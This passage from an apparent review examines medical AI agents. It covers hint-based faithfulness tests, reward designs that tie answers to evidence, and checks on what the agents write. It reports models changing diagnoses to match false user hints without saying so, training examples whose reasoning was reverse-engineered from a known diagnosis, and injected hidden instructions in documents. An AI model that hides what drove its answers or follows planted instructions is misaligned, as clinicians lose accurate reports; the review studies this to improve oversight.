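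The checking is also less independent than one might expect with ten tools. After training, RadAgent typically got the draft from CT-Chat, ran the classifier once, and then sent a series of questions back to CT-Chat.

### The hint experiment

Roschewitz and colleagues sampled 1,000 CT studies and picked one disease at random for each. They compared the agent's finding without a hint to its findings after a true hint and after a false one. For a scan without calcified artery walls, for example, the false hint was "I think the scan shows arterial wall calcification." They then estimated two conditional probabilities:

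- robustness: R = P(ŷ_wrong = y* | ŷ_orig = y*)
- faithfulness: F = P(A = 1 | ŷ_h ≠ ŷ_orig, ŷ_h = h)

Here y* is the correct disease label, and ŷ_orig is the agent's finding without a hint. ŷ_wrong is its finding after the false hint, ŷ_h is its finding after either hint, and h is the finding the hint suggested. A is 1 if the agent explicitly acknowledges the hint in its report or trace, and 0 otherwise. R is the share of initially correct findings that stay correct after a false hint. F is the share of findings changed to match a hint for which the agent acknowledged the hint.

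False hints overturned 16.3% of RadAgent's correct findings and 41.1% of those made by CT-Chat by itself, giving robustness scores of 83.7% and 58.9%. On faithfulness, RadAgent scored 37.0% and CT-Chat scored 0.0%.

The 37.0% acknowledgment rate seems to be based on about 165 findings that changed to match the hint. To check the labels, the researchers drew up to 100 acknowledged and 100 unacknowledged cases. They obtained only 61 acknowledged ones, so 61 should be the total, and 61 / 0.370 is about 165. The agent didn't acknowledge the hint in the other 104 or so. With so few cases, a rough 95% interval for the rate is 30% to 44%.

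A language model, Qwen3-235B, judged whether the agent had acknowledged the hint. A second model, GPT-5.4 mini, relabelled the 161 sampled cases and agreed in 91% of them. If the disagreements all went in one direction, the score would be about 28% or 46%, not 37%. Because of such errors, Roschewitz and colleagues treat their faithfulness scores as upper bounds.

The judge's instructions also set a generous standard. They accept the sentence "The user suggests bronchiectasis, which is consistent with the findings" (bronchiectasis is a widening of the airways). That sentence presents the hint and the scan as agreeing, even if the agent would not have reported the disease without the hint. The last answer in the pneumonia table has the same flaw. It cites an opacity and adds that the classifier's score of 0.72 is consistent with it, although the score alone produced the diagnosis.

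On the other hand, 37.0% could be too low. RadAgent generates its text partly at random, so some findings would have changed between two runs even without a hint. In those cases, the agent had no influence to acknowledge. If 30 of the 165 changes were due to chance and the agent acknowledged the hint in none of them, it acknowledged 61 of 135 real influences, or 45%. A second run without the hint would show how many chance changes to expect.

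CT-Chat's 0.0% is a poor baseline. CT-Chat writes only a report, so it has no trace in which to acknowledge a hint, and radiology reports don't normally discuss the wording of the request. Any system that writes out its reasoning has a better chance of scoring above zero, whether or not it uses tools. Scoring RadAgent's final reports without their traces would make the comparison fairer. The robustness comparison is sounder, because either system can resist a false hint.

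The test also uses a user's hint rather than a tool output. An agent might acknowledge tool outputs more readily, since citing them is part of its task. The hint could also affect the diagnosis through a tool. CT-Chat accepts a text prompt along with the scan, so if RadAgent copied the hint into that prompt, CT-Chat might add the hinted disease to its draft. RadAgent could then correctly cite CT-Chat for a finding that originated in the user's hint.

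Nothing in RadAgent's training rewarded acknowledgement. The reward covered report quality, the success and variety of tool calls, and an LLM judge's scores for following the checklist and calling tools in a sensible order. When the researchers left out the judge's scores, the agent stopped following the checklist. RadAgent's traces are therefore orderly partly because training rewarded order, so the order alone is weak evidence that the steps produced the findings.

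### The same test on reasoning models

Roschewitz and colleagues adapted the test from *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Yanda Chen et al., 2025), which added six kinds of hint to multiple-choice questions. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time, as reported in *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026). Explanations that left out the hint were longer than those that mentioned it, so a longer explanation is not a sign of candour. In 2023, Turpin and colleagues had already shown that models followed cues such as an expert's supposed opinion without mentioning them.

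Both of those reasoning models date from early 2025. Young repeated the test on 12 open models, some released as late as early 2026. Each model answered 498 questions, once without a hint and once with each of the six kinds of hint. Hints changed 10,276 answers. The share of these in which the model acknowledged the hint ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. A model's family and training method predicted this share better than its size did. The hints most like RadAgent's exploit a model's tendency to agree with people. Models acknowledged these 53.9% of the time, the second-lowest rate of the six kinds.

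Newer models can acknowledge hints much more often than Claude 3.7 Sonnet did, but users may never see many of these acknowledgements. Reasoning models first write a "thinking" text and then an answer. In a keyword search, Young found acknowledgements in about 87.5% of the thinking texts but only 28.6% of the answers. Young suggests that the models recognise the hint's influence and suppress it. That goes further than the evidence, because a short answer leaves out most of the reasoning anyway, and a keyword search can't show whether a mention of the hint treats it as a reason. Whatever the explanation, if the software hides the intermediate text, as MedRAX's does, a clinician won't see an acknowledgement that appears only there. Similarly, the arithmetic agents that noted a conflict in their reasoning rarely warned the user.

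Scores from different studies are hard to compare. Young reports that three ways of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave rates up to 12.9 points apart, so it means little that RadAgent's 37.0% is close to DeepSeek-R1's 39%. Rates also depend on the kind of influence. In a logic-puzzle experiment that Young cites, DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. A rate measured for hints from users therefore can't be used as the rate for classifier scores.

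### When leaving out a hint is not a false account

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that the hint test wrongly counts incomplete reasons as unfaithful. Written reasoning compresses a very large computation into a few sentences, so it can leave out a hint and still describe steps that affected the answer.

The researchers tested this on three small open models. By the hint test, at least 80% of the explanations were unfaithful. The researchers then replaced each of those explanations with three dots and asked for the answer again. In many settings, this changed more than 20% of the answers, and in one setting about 60%. Those answers depended on the written reasoning, even though it never mentioned the hint.

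Zaman and Srivastava also generated 128 responses to each question and estimated the chance that at least one of k responses would mention the hint:

chance = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Here n is the number of responses that followed the hint, c is the number of those that mentioned it, and C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. When the hint was a professor's opinion, the chance for Gemma 3 4B rose to nearly 90% with 16 responses, while the other two models stayed below 50%. When the hint was hidden in the question's formatting, extra responses barely raised the chance. The researchers conclude that much of the failure to mention the professor is incompleteness. But a 90% chance over 16 responses requires only about a 13% chance in each, and a clinician normally gets one report.

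Their objection applies to some of RadAgent's cases. Suppose a hint about calcification prompts the agent to query a tool, and the tool finds calcification. A report that cites the tool's finding omits the hint but still cites real evidence. In another case, the tool finds nothing and the agent reports calcification anyway. F counts both cases as unfaithful if the report never mentions the hint. Researchers could distinguish them by keeping the hint and falsifying the tool's answer, since only the first diagnosis should then change.

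Even the first report could still mislead the person who gave the hint. A doctor who suspects calcification, says so in the request and receives a report of calcification will probably take it as an independent second opinion. If the finding would have been absent without the remark, the report is partly repeating the doctor's own suspicion. The hint test counts only findings that changed, so the hint mattered in every case it scores, except those where the finding changed by chance.

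How much the written reasoning matters also varies with the task. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites evidence that reasoning tends to be faithful when a model needs it to reach the answer, and that models often keep writing long after they have settled on one. If so, the reasons a model gives for an obvious diagnosis would be the least informative about how it reached that diagnosis.

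### Training examples that start from the diagnosis

A model can also learn to give reasons from examples in which the conclusion came first. Zhou and colleagues trained Med-Agentic on such examples. Gemini 3 Flash wrote them with access to the image and the diagnosis, but had to reason as if it had only the tool reports. The prompt required reasoning that is "strictly reverse-engineered".

The diagnosis had already shaped the observations, the choice of tools and the conclusion before Gemini wrote the justification. The "tool reports" are short observations about features such as colour, density or margins. Gemini had written them earlier, from prompts that included the disease name and a description of how the disease typically looks. In a planning step, Gemini then received the diagnosis and all the results, and had to explain which tools it would use as if it had seen neither.

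Zhou and colleagues wanted to prevent what they call leakage. The trained model won't have the diagnosis when it examines a new patient, so an example that referred to a known label would teach it to rely on information it lacks. They supplied the image to make sure the justifications were accurate. Both aims are reasonable, but the instruction only removes signs of the diagnosis from the justifications, which were still generated with the diagnosis as an input.

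Suppose that in the pneumonia case the log contains the classifier's output of 0.72 and the report's "absent", and the supplied diagnosis is pneumonia. The writing model has about 40 words to make pneumonia look like the natural conclusion. If the supplied diagnosis were "no pneumonia", it would have to make the same log appear to support that instead. A model trained on many such examples would rarely be shown reasoning in which the evidence conflicts or falls short of a diagnosis.

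Zhou and colleagues filtered the examples, but mostly for how they read:

- One filter rejected observations whose labels contained any of 317 disease terms.
- Another searched for 74 phrases that would reveal the hidden information, such as "as the label says". It rejected about 4.1% of responses overall and 0.9% by the end.
- A third checked that the reasoning used only tools named in the plan and followed the required format.

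Two clinicians then reviewed 200 examples and judged 186 (93.0%) "faithful and forward-looking", meaning that the reasoning could plausibly have come before the diagnosis. They considered 11 borderline and found hindsight in three. The researchers removed those three and similar examples, 168 in all. Under Jacovi and Goldberg's distinction between plausibility and faithfulness, the clinicians were rating plausibility. The writing model had the diagnosis from the start, so the 93.0% measures how often its text read as if it had been written without it.

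The trained model's own reasons may still affect its diagnosis. When it examines a new patient, it isn't given the answer, and it writes its observations before its diagnosis. Zhou and colleagues tested whether the diagnosis depends on those observations by editing one, keeping the rest fixed and having the model generate the diagnosis again for 6,033 test images.

| Edit to one observation | Diagnoses that changed | Accuracy |
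|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 69.7% |
| Change only its heading | 3.2% | 68.9% |
| Delete an irrelevant observation | 4.6% | 68.4% |
| Delete a relevant observation | 13.4% | 61.8% |
| Replace it with a contradictory one | 22.8% | 55.6% |

The content of the observations clearly matters, since deleting a relevant one changed about three times as many diagnoses as deleting an irrelevant one. When a contradictory observation changed the diagnosis, 72.4% of the changes went in the direction the researchers had specified beforehand. But more than three quarters of diagnoses did not change when a contradictory observation was present. Some of them should have stayed the same, because the model typically makes five or six observations and also has the image.

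Editing the written observations can't show whether the model chose its diagnosis before writing them. The model sees the image first, so it may settle on a diagnosis and then write observations to suit it, and editing those observations could still change the final answer. A stronger test would check whether the observations are true of the image. Zhou and colleagues did this for new training examples that Gemini wrote without any information about the diagnosis, and clinicians judged that the image supported 85.0% of 200 sampled observations.

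### A language model that explains another model's probability

Reasons written after a decision can be accurate if the writer has good information about what produced the decision. *DiagnoLLM* (Xu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies this idea to Alzheimer's disease. A small neural network computes the probability of the disease from clinical and genetic data. A standard method, integrated gradients, then estimates how much each input contributed by tracking how the network's output changes as the inputs move from reference values to the patient's own. A language model, GPT-4o-mini, receives the probability and the five most influential inputs and writes a report for a clinician or a patient.

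For one patient, the network gave a probability of 0.83, and the main inputs included high triglycerides, low albumin and high creatinine. If the report cited the patient's age instead, a reader with the list of main inputs could see the mismatch. There is no such list for RadAgent, because the same language model weighs the tool results and writes the reasons, and nobody has calculated what each result contributed.

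The separation is incomplete because the prompt also asks the language model for its own yes-or-no decision. If that decision differed from the network's, the list of inputs would explain the wrong decision. In the evaluation, all the reports matched the network's decisions.

The reports often failed to use the information they had. Three raters with clinical training assessed 60 of them on several points:

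| Raters' question | Yes |
|---|---|
| Do you agree with the decision? | 100% |
| Does the report suggest useful next steps? | 94.2% |
| Does it mention the key inputs? | 45.0% |
| Does the explanation connect logically to the conclusion? | 17.5% |

One report for a physician gave only the patient's age as a reason, although other inputs had more influence. Even when the advice was good and the decision was correct, the stated reasons often left out what the network had used.

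One possible explanation is that the language model's own diagnosis can differ from the network's. Xu and colleagues compared the two on patients who had Alzheimer's disease but a negative value for one genetic measure. Diagnosing by itself, the language model was right for 38.7% of them, compared with 89.2% for the network. (The paper reports 100 patients, which doesn't fit these percentages, so the exact figures are doubtful.) The language model tended to treat the negative value as evidence against the disease, even when the measure was too uncertain to count for much. To explain the network's diagnosis of such a patient, it would have to justify a conclusion it would not have reached, and citing familiar risk factors such as age is an easy way to do that.

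## Which designs and training methods tie the answer to the evidence?

The best-supported method is a training reward that gives no credit for a correct answer unless the agent's cited evidence supports what it writes. In one study, this cut unsupported claims from 31.8% to 4.7% and made the answers depend more on the evidence. But the agent in that study cited retrieved text rather than the outputs of specialist models. None of the studies in this section tests disclosure.

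| Approach | When it acts | What it mainly improves | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward good use of evidence | Training | Accurate reporting, and in one study dependence | The stated reason may still not be the real one |
| Screen tool outputs | Before the model reads them | Correctness | The screener can share the model's weaknesses |
| Check what the agent writes | Before it enters the record | Accurate reporting and correctness | Plausible but false sources get through |
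| Measure confidence by repetition | After several runs | None of the four directly | Repeated errors look like confidence |

A simpler option is to withhold the image, as CXReasonAgent's developers did, but such an agent can only answer questions that its tools cover.

### Rewarding correct use of a measurement

*X-Ragent* describes a vision-language model that interprets a chest X-ray in two turns. In the first turn, it assesses the image and chooses up to five tool calls. It can outline a region, enlarge it, or query a larger language model about how a disease usually looks on an X-ray. Separately, a fixed program calculates the cardiothoracic ratio, the difference in size between the lungs, and any sideways shift of the structures between them. In the second turn, the model reads these results and answers.

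The developers trained the model on written examples and then by reinforcement learning, with this reward for each attempt:

R = R_format + R_acc × [1 + λm·R_CXR − λt·R_tool]

- R_format is 0 for a properly formatted attempt and −1 for a malformed one.
- R_acc is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong.
- R_CXR is the share of the relevant measurements that the reasoning interprets correctly, according to fixed rules.
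- R_tool is the number of tool calls the model chose to make.
- λm and λt are weights, set to 0.5 and 0.05.

Suppose a multiple-choice question asks for the most likely diagnosis, and the program returns a cardiothoracic ratio of 0.56. Two attempts each make two tool calls and correctly interpret the ratio as a sign of an enlarged heart. The first attempt chooses heart failure, which is right, and the second chooses pneumonia:

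- right answer: R = 0 + 1 × [1 + 0.5 × 1 − 0.05 × 2] = 1.4
- wrong answer: R = 0 + 0 × [1 + 0.5 × 1 − 0.05 × 2] = 0

If the developers had added the terms instead of multiplying by R_acc, the wrong answer would have earned 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4 for its good use of evidence. A third attempt that chose heart failure but misread the ratio would earn 0.9. Training therefore rewards correct use of the measurement only when the answer is right.

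On ChestAgentBench, the agent scored 71.7% when the reward multiplied its terms and 69.8% when the reward added them. Without the measurement and tool-cost terms, the agent scored 69.4%. The difference between multiplying and adding is about 48 questions out of 2,500. The paper gives only one figure for each version, so some of that difference may come from chance variation between training runs.

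These scores measure correctness, not whether the reasoning agreed with the measurements more often after training. A model that recognised heart failure from the image alone and then added an accurate sentence about the ratio would also receive a reward of 1.4. The reward therefore encourages the model to report measurements accurately but not to disclose what its answer was based on, a limitation it shares with TEA-CXA's reward.

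The developers' case for this design rests on a claim in their introduction that medical agents "frequently ignore or misinterpret" tool outputs. They don't measure how often this happens. The nearest thing to a test of dependence is in the appendix, where they switched off parts of the trained agent:

| What the agent could use | Accuracy on ChestAgentBench |
|---|---|
| Everything | 71.7% |
| No measurements | 70.8% |
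| No outlining or enlarging | 70.1% |
| No disease descriptions | 69.5% |
| None of these | 67.4% |

The developers tested the agent by removing outputs and scoring only its accuracy. They didn't falsify or swap any outputs. R_CXR covers only the measurement outputs, and removing those lowered accuracy by just 0.9 points. The agent chose to call a tool on only 53.2% of the questions.

In one published case, a tool's output misled the model. The tool reported that the right lung was little more than a third the size of the left, but this measurement was invalid for that type of image. After receiving it, the model switched from the right answer to a wrong one.

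The written examples also share a weakness with Med-Agentic's, because the language model that wrote the reasoning for 4,000 of the 7,715 examples was given the correct findings. The developers did discard reasoning that copied those findings too closely.

### Withholding credit from unsupported answers

*X-Ragent* rewards good use of evidence only when the answer is right. *MedAgent-R1* (Chen, Zhang and Cai, 2026) instead rewards a right answer only when the evidence supports the explanation. Its agent answers medical questions from text. It searches clinical guidelines, a database of drugs and diseases, and research abstracts, then writes a short explanation in which each claim must cite a numbered search result.

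When training rewarded only correct answers, accuracy rose from 69.6% to 74.6%, but the share of unsupported claims also rose, from 16.5% to 31.8%. A claim counted as unsupported if it cited nothing or if none of its cited results supported it.

In one example, the agent correctly recommended a diabetes drug but wrote that a trial had found 38% fewer major cardiovascular events. The agent had not retrieved the trial, which found 14% fewer of these events and 38% fewer cardiovascular deaths.

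The new reward is:

R = r_acc × gate + 0.2·r_valid + 0.5·r_faith + 0.1·r_concise

A separate language program scores how well the cited results support each claim, from 0 to 1. If every claim scores above 0.7, the gate is 1 and r_faith is the average score. Otherwise, the gate is 0 and r_faith is −0.5. The other two terms are r_valid, the share of searches that returned relevant text, and r_concise, which is −1/8 per search, with a minimum of −1.

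Three invented attempts show the effect. Each makes three relevant searches, and supported explanations have an average score of 0.9.

| Attempt | Calculation | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer, every claim supported | 1 + 0.2 + 0.45 − 0.04 | 1.61 |
| Wrong answer, every claim supported | 0 + 0.2 + 0.45 − 0.04 | 0.61 |
| Right answer, one claim unsupported | 0 + 0.2 − 0.25 − 0.04 | −0.09 |

A wrong answer with good citations therefore gets a higher reward than a right answer with one bad citation. This makes sense if the goal is to give clinicians reasons they can check, but it could teach a model to write safe statements instead of answering well. Accuracy held at 75.1% with the chosen weights. When Chen and colleagues doubled the weight on r_faith, accuracy fell to 74.1% and the model began to hedge.

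The results are strong evidence that the full reward improves reporting. With it, the share of unsupported claims fell to 4.7%. The share was 12.8% when the researchers removed the gate but kept r_faith, so the gate accounts for much of the reduction. GPT-5.5 judged the claims, and two physicians who checked a sample of 300 found a similar gap between the models (29.9% unsupported with the accuracy-only reward and 5.2% with the full one).

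The researchers also tested whether the answers depended on the search results. They replaced each question's results with results for a different question or with a notice that nothing relevant had been found.

| Training | Own results | Another question's results | No results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written examples only | 69.6% | 61.3% | 57.9% |
| Rewarded for accuracy only | 74.6% | 69.4% | 67.8% |
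| Full reward | 75.1% | 58.5% | 54.6% |

The first column matches the averages over the complete question sets, but the other two seem to come from a sample of 800 questions, so the drops are approximate. The comparison between models is clearer. The two models did about equally well when given the results retrieved for the question they were answering. When given another question's results, the model trained on the full reward scored 11 points below the accuracy-only model, so its answers evidently depended more on the retrieved results.

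That dependence lowers accuracy when a search fails. The accuracy-only model could answer from memory instead, and the other model did so less successfully. Some of the drop may occur because the agent is instructed to say when evidence is insufficient, and such an answer might count as wrong.

The test shows that the search results matter across many questions, but it doesn't show that a particular answer came from the passage it cites. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their method can enforce support for claims but can't ensure that the cited evidence led to the answer. An agent could still choose a diagnosis from memory and then find a passage that supports it.

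The method would also need changes to work with a classifier. A guideline can fully support the claim that doctors should prescribe a certain drug, but a classifier score of 0.72 can't fully support a diagnosis of pneumonia on its own. The reward calculation would need to include something like the classifier's error rates to determine whether the score supports the diagnosis.

### Screening outputs before the model reads them

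Another approach, used in *X-Ragent*, is a fixed rule that stops bad tool outputs from reaching the model. X-Ragent's measurements are valid only for X-rays in which the beam entered through the patient's back, so the software first classifies the view and withholds the measurements for any other view. It also withholds them if the outlines of the heart and lungs fail a quality check. The two checks exclude measurements for 31% of ChestAgentBench questions. For one image, the withheld cardiothoracic ratio was 1.79, which would mean a heart much wider than the chest.

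The rule is sensible, but the evidence that it improves answers is weak. The developers ran the agent with and without the view check. On 17 questions the agent was right only with the check, and on 11 it was right only without it. If the check made no difference, a split at least that uneven would occur about 35% of the time.

The breakdown by image type helps estimate how much of this could be noise. The check should change nothing for the 1,887 images with a suitable view, yet eight answers became right and eight became wrong. Among the other 613, nine became right and three became wrong. Chance variation at the same rate would change about five answers in that group rather than 12, so the check probably had some effect, but on very few answers.

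A similar rule could help the clinician who knows that a classifier does badly on bedside X-rays. The software could withhold the classifier's score for those images so that it couldn't influence the diagnosis. The agent would then have to treat the score as missing, not as a normal result. But such a rule catches only problems the developers anticipated.

*Not All Evidence Is Admissible* proposes a more general screen. It argues that a model shouldn't judge its tools while working out the answer, because by then it already leans towards a diagnosis and will rate an output that fits that diagnosis as more reliable than one that contradicts it.

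The researchers therefore split the work between two copies of a vision-language model. Software writes each tool output on a "card", along with the material behind it, such as an outline drawn on the image. One copy, the Checker, receives the image and the cards but not the tentative diagnosis, and selects which cards to admit. The other, the Solver, answers from the image and the admitted cards. Neither copy gets extra training.

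The clearest test is glaucoma screening on 400 photographs of the back of the eye. Three programs outline the optic disc and the hollow at its centre, and the ratio of the hollow's height to the disc's helps to indicate glaucoma. When the Solver received all three cards, 178 answers that had been right without them became wrong. The overall score hardly changed, as the table shows, so the cards must also have corrected a good share of the Solver's errors. The image scores are balanced accuracy, which is the average of the accuracy for patients with the disease and the accuracy for patients without it, so guessing gives 0.5.

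| Cards given to the Solver | Glaucoma | Pneumonia on chest X-rays | Exam questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.636 | 0.676 | 65.0% |
| All | 0.627 | 0.821 | 72.3% |
| Random, same number as the Checker admits | 0.637 | 0.803 | 71.8% |
| Only those the Checker rejects | 0.659 | 0.579 | 69.7% |
| Only those the Checker admits | 0.730 | 0.837 | 72.9% |

The random cards are a good control because a filter can help just by giving the model less to read. The Checker's cards beat them on all three tasks, so it chose better evidence. The benefit was large for glaucoma but small on the other two tasks, where most cards were already useful. On glaucoma, even the rejected cards did slightly better than no cards, so the Checker may be discarding some useful evidence.

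For glaucoma, the researchers could compare the ratio on each card with the true one, and they counted the card as wrong if the ratio was off by more than 0.10. For patients with glaucoma, the Checker rejected 81% of the wrong cards and 13% of the correct ones. For patients without glaucoma, it rejected 78% of the wrong cards and 24% of the correct ones. If half the cards for patients without glaucoma were wrong, about 22% of those the Checker admitted would still be wrong (0.22 / (0.22 + 0.76)).

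The evidence for separating the judging of tool outputs from answering is less direct. An agent that called the same tools and judged their outputs while answering scored 0.544 on glaucoma, worse than the Solver with no cards. But this agent differed in other ways, such as not using the Solver's majority vote over eight answers.

The low score doesn't fit the argument about a tentative diagnosis very well either. An agent that favoured its own first impression should have rejected outputs that contradicted it and stayed near 0.636. The lower score suggests that wrong outputs overrode the agent's judgement, the other problem the researchers describe. They could test for bias by showing the Checker the Solver's tentative diagnosis and seeing whether the Checker admitted different cards.

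Screening mainly improves correctness, but it also narrows what could have caused an answer. The Solver can't have relied on a card it never saw, so a clinician with the list of admitted cards can rule out direct influence from the others. But the Solver can still answer from the image and cite an admitted card as its reason. And if the Checker removed the report's "absent" in the pneumonia case, the final answer might not mention that the sources had disagreed.

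The Checker would also have trouble verifying the classifier's output in that case. It can compare an outline with an image, but a score of 0.72 comes with nothing to inspect, so the Checker would have to judge whether the X-ray shows pneumonia, using the same model as the Solver.

### Checking what the agent writes

Software can also check an agent's statements before they reach a patient's record. *Safeguarding Agentic AI in Radiology Workflows* (Eminovic, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) tested this on written records, without images. Six agents completed tasks such as recording whether anyone had told the treating doctor about a finding, or preparing notes for a cancer meeting. The researchers wrote 48 fictional cases and made a second version of 43 of them, containing a plausible but misleading document.

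The study compared three levels of protection. The first checked only basics such as access rights and the patient's identity. The second added 11 fixed rules, such as whether a cited source exists and is up to date. The third added a language model that compared each entry with the records and looked for overstated certainty, contradictions and omissions. The agent could revise a blocked entry twice.

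In one case, a CT scan showed an unexpected blood clot in the lungs, and there was no record that anyone had reported it. An X-ray report from the day before noted that a different finding, fluid around the lung, had been communicated by telephone. The agent copied that note into the CT summary, which could have implied that the doctors already knew the CT results. A rule blocked the entry because the note came from a different examination. The agent then removed it and asked for someone to report the clot.

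The table shows how often a run contained a serious error, meaning one that could immediately affect the patient's care.

| Protection | Runs with a serious error | Blocked entries that were actually wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Basic checks | 19.4% | – |
| With rules | 16.7% | 71 of 196 (36%) |
| With rules and a language model | 13.2% | 191 of 595 (32%) |

Together, the rules and the language model prevented about a third of the serious errors, a reduction of 6.2 points (95% interval 3.0 to 9.5). The effect of the rules alone could be zero. Of the runs in which the safeguards correctly blocked something, 24% still ended with a serious error. Sometimes the agent removed only the part that had triggered the block and resubmitted the rest.

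About two thirds of the blocks were false alarms. Even a fairly accurate checker can produce many false alarms if most entries are correct. Suppose 10 of 100 entries are wrong, and the checker catches all of them but also blocks 15% of the correct ones. It would make 10 correct blocks and about 14 false ones. In preliminary tests, the language model had wrongly stopped three or four of 20 correct sequences of actions. The false alarms didn't reduce the share of tasks completed, because the agents could revise their entries, but in a hospital each false alarm might need a person's attention.

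The checker did much better against obvious manipulation. In the same preliminary tests, it stopped 24 of 25 scripted attacks in which a document contained hidden instructions. The misleading documents in the main test contained only false or irrelevant statements that looked ordinary, with no instructions. With both safeguards in place, 17.4% of runs with these documents still ended with a serious error.

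Agents opened the misleading document in 83% of runs, whether or not a serious error followed. Of the seriously wrong statements, 58% cited that document, so the source they gave was real but misleading. Using a stronger language model as the checker didn't help either, though Eminovic and colleagues tried this with only two agents.

These checks make the agent's reporting more accurate and, to a lesser extent, its answers more often correct, but they can't show what led the agent to its answer. In the pneumonia case, a checker could at least require the answer to mention both the 0.72 and the report's "absent", so the clinician would know they conflict. TUNE's answer critic instead chooses between two finished answers without checking their reasons.

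### Measuring confidence by repeating the case

Developers can also run an agent several times on the same patient and treat agreement between the runs as a sign of confidence. This can flag an unstable diagnosis for review, but agreement is weak evidence that the diagnosis is right or that it came from the tools.

In the glaucoma study, the Solver answered each case eight times and took the majority vote, yet 178 answers went from right to wrong when it received all the cards. A five-to-three vote would have signalled doubt, but all eight runs can agree on the same mistake when they read the same wrong measurement.

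Errors also recurred in the radiology records study. The researchers ran two of the agents three times each, and repeated runs agreed in 87.5% to 89.3% of cases, well above chance. Using different models does not always prevent shared errors either. With only basic checks, all six agents made serious errors in three of the 48 fictional cases.

Comparing the reasoning across runs, as well as the diagnoses, would show whether a model reaches the same answer for different reasons. Eight runs might all conclude pneumonia but cite different evidence, for example. CodeV showed this pattern when researchers spoiled its image crops. Consistent reasons would be more reassuring, but a model can also repeat the same false explanation every time.

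Some of the repeat runs would be more useful with a tool output changed, because they would then test dependence as well as stability.
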